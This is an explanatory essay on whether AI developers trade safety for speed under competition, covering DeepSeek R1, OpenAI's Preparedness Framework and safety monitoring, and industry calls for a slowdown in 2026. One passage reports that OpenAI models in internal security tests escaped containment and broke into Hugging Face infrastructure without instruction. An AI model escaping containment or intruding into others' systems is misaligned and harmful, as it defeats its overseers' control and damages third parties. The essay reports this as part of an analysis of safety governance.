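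None of these rules lets a developer lower its safeguards merely because an unseen rival might leap ahead. That restrains worst-case planning, although written rules don't determine how fast a company works or how it judges borderline test results.

A company may also be wrong to think that speed benefits it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines enemy cities racing to pull wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't show that a city benefits from bringing in a horse, just as evidence that a rival is moving fast doesn't show that a developer would gain by moving faster.

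### The surprise over DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests and was much cheaper to use. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors had not expected a company with less access to advanced chips to come so close to OpenAI.

Much of the surprise at DeepSeek, which resembled a dark horse, arose because others had not noticed how far it had already advanced. In December 2024 the company had published a technical report on the model underlying R1, including its low training cost. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that this model fitted the existing trend of falling costs. Anyone who accepted his argument would have had less reason to think that DeepSeek's next result might be far better than expected.

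OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said his company would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but it had announced in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, so the release is poor evidence that DeepSeek made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI added the clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April, but the timing alone doesn't show that DeepSeek prompted it.

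Altman's statement is evidence that a surprising rival can make a leader want to move faster, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI gave up any safety. Showing that would require comparing how much testing OpenAI had planned for each model before January 20 with how much it then did.

### Holding back in 2026

OpenAI has also given up some speed for safety despite close competition. During internal security tests in 2026, its models escaped containment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face and their safeguards had been reduced for the tests.

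In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security. According to Constantin, the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs. This figure is an unusually clear measure of part of a safety margin, because OpenAI could have used that computing power to progress faster.

On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a model at that level.

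On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue certain kinds of advanced training. The requirement would address a model's dangers whether or not a rival was close behind.

Other calls for restraint openly depended on what competitors would do. In July, staff at several leading AI companies asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up (ABC7 New York, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). On September 12, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

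Any of the AI developers could have slowed down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explain that the proposals instead relied on joint action and, to some extent, regulation. They list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement in the industry within days.

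A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs to know whether they have. In the models of pacing and deployment lags, hidden progress can undermine an agreement to slow down. OpenAI's paper on democratic governance proposes that laboratories act jointly and that governments help them monitor one another and coordinate.

Coordination can also create legal risks. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. A company can strengthen its safeguards because of its own test results, as OpenAI did in August, without the kind of agreement between competitors that the suit alleges.
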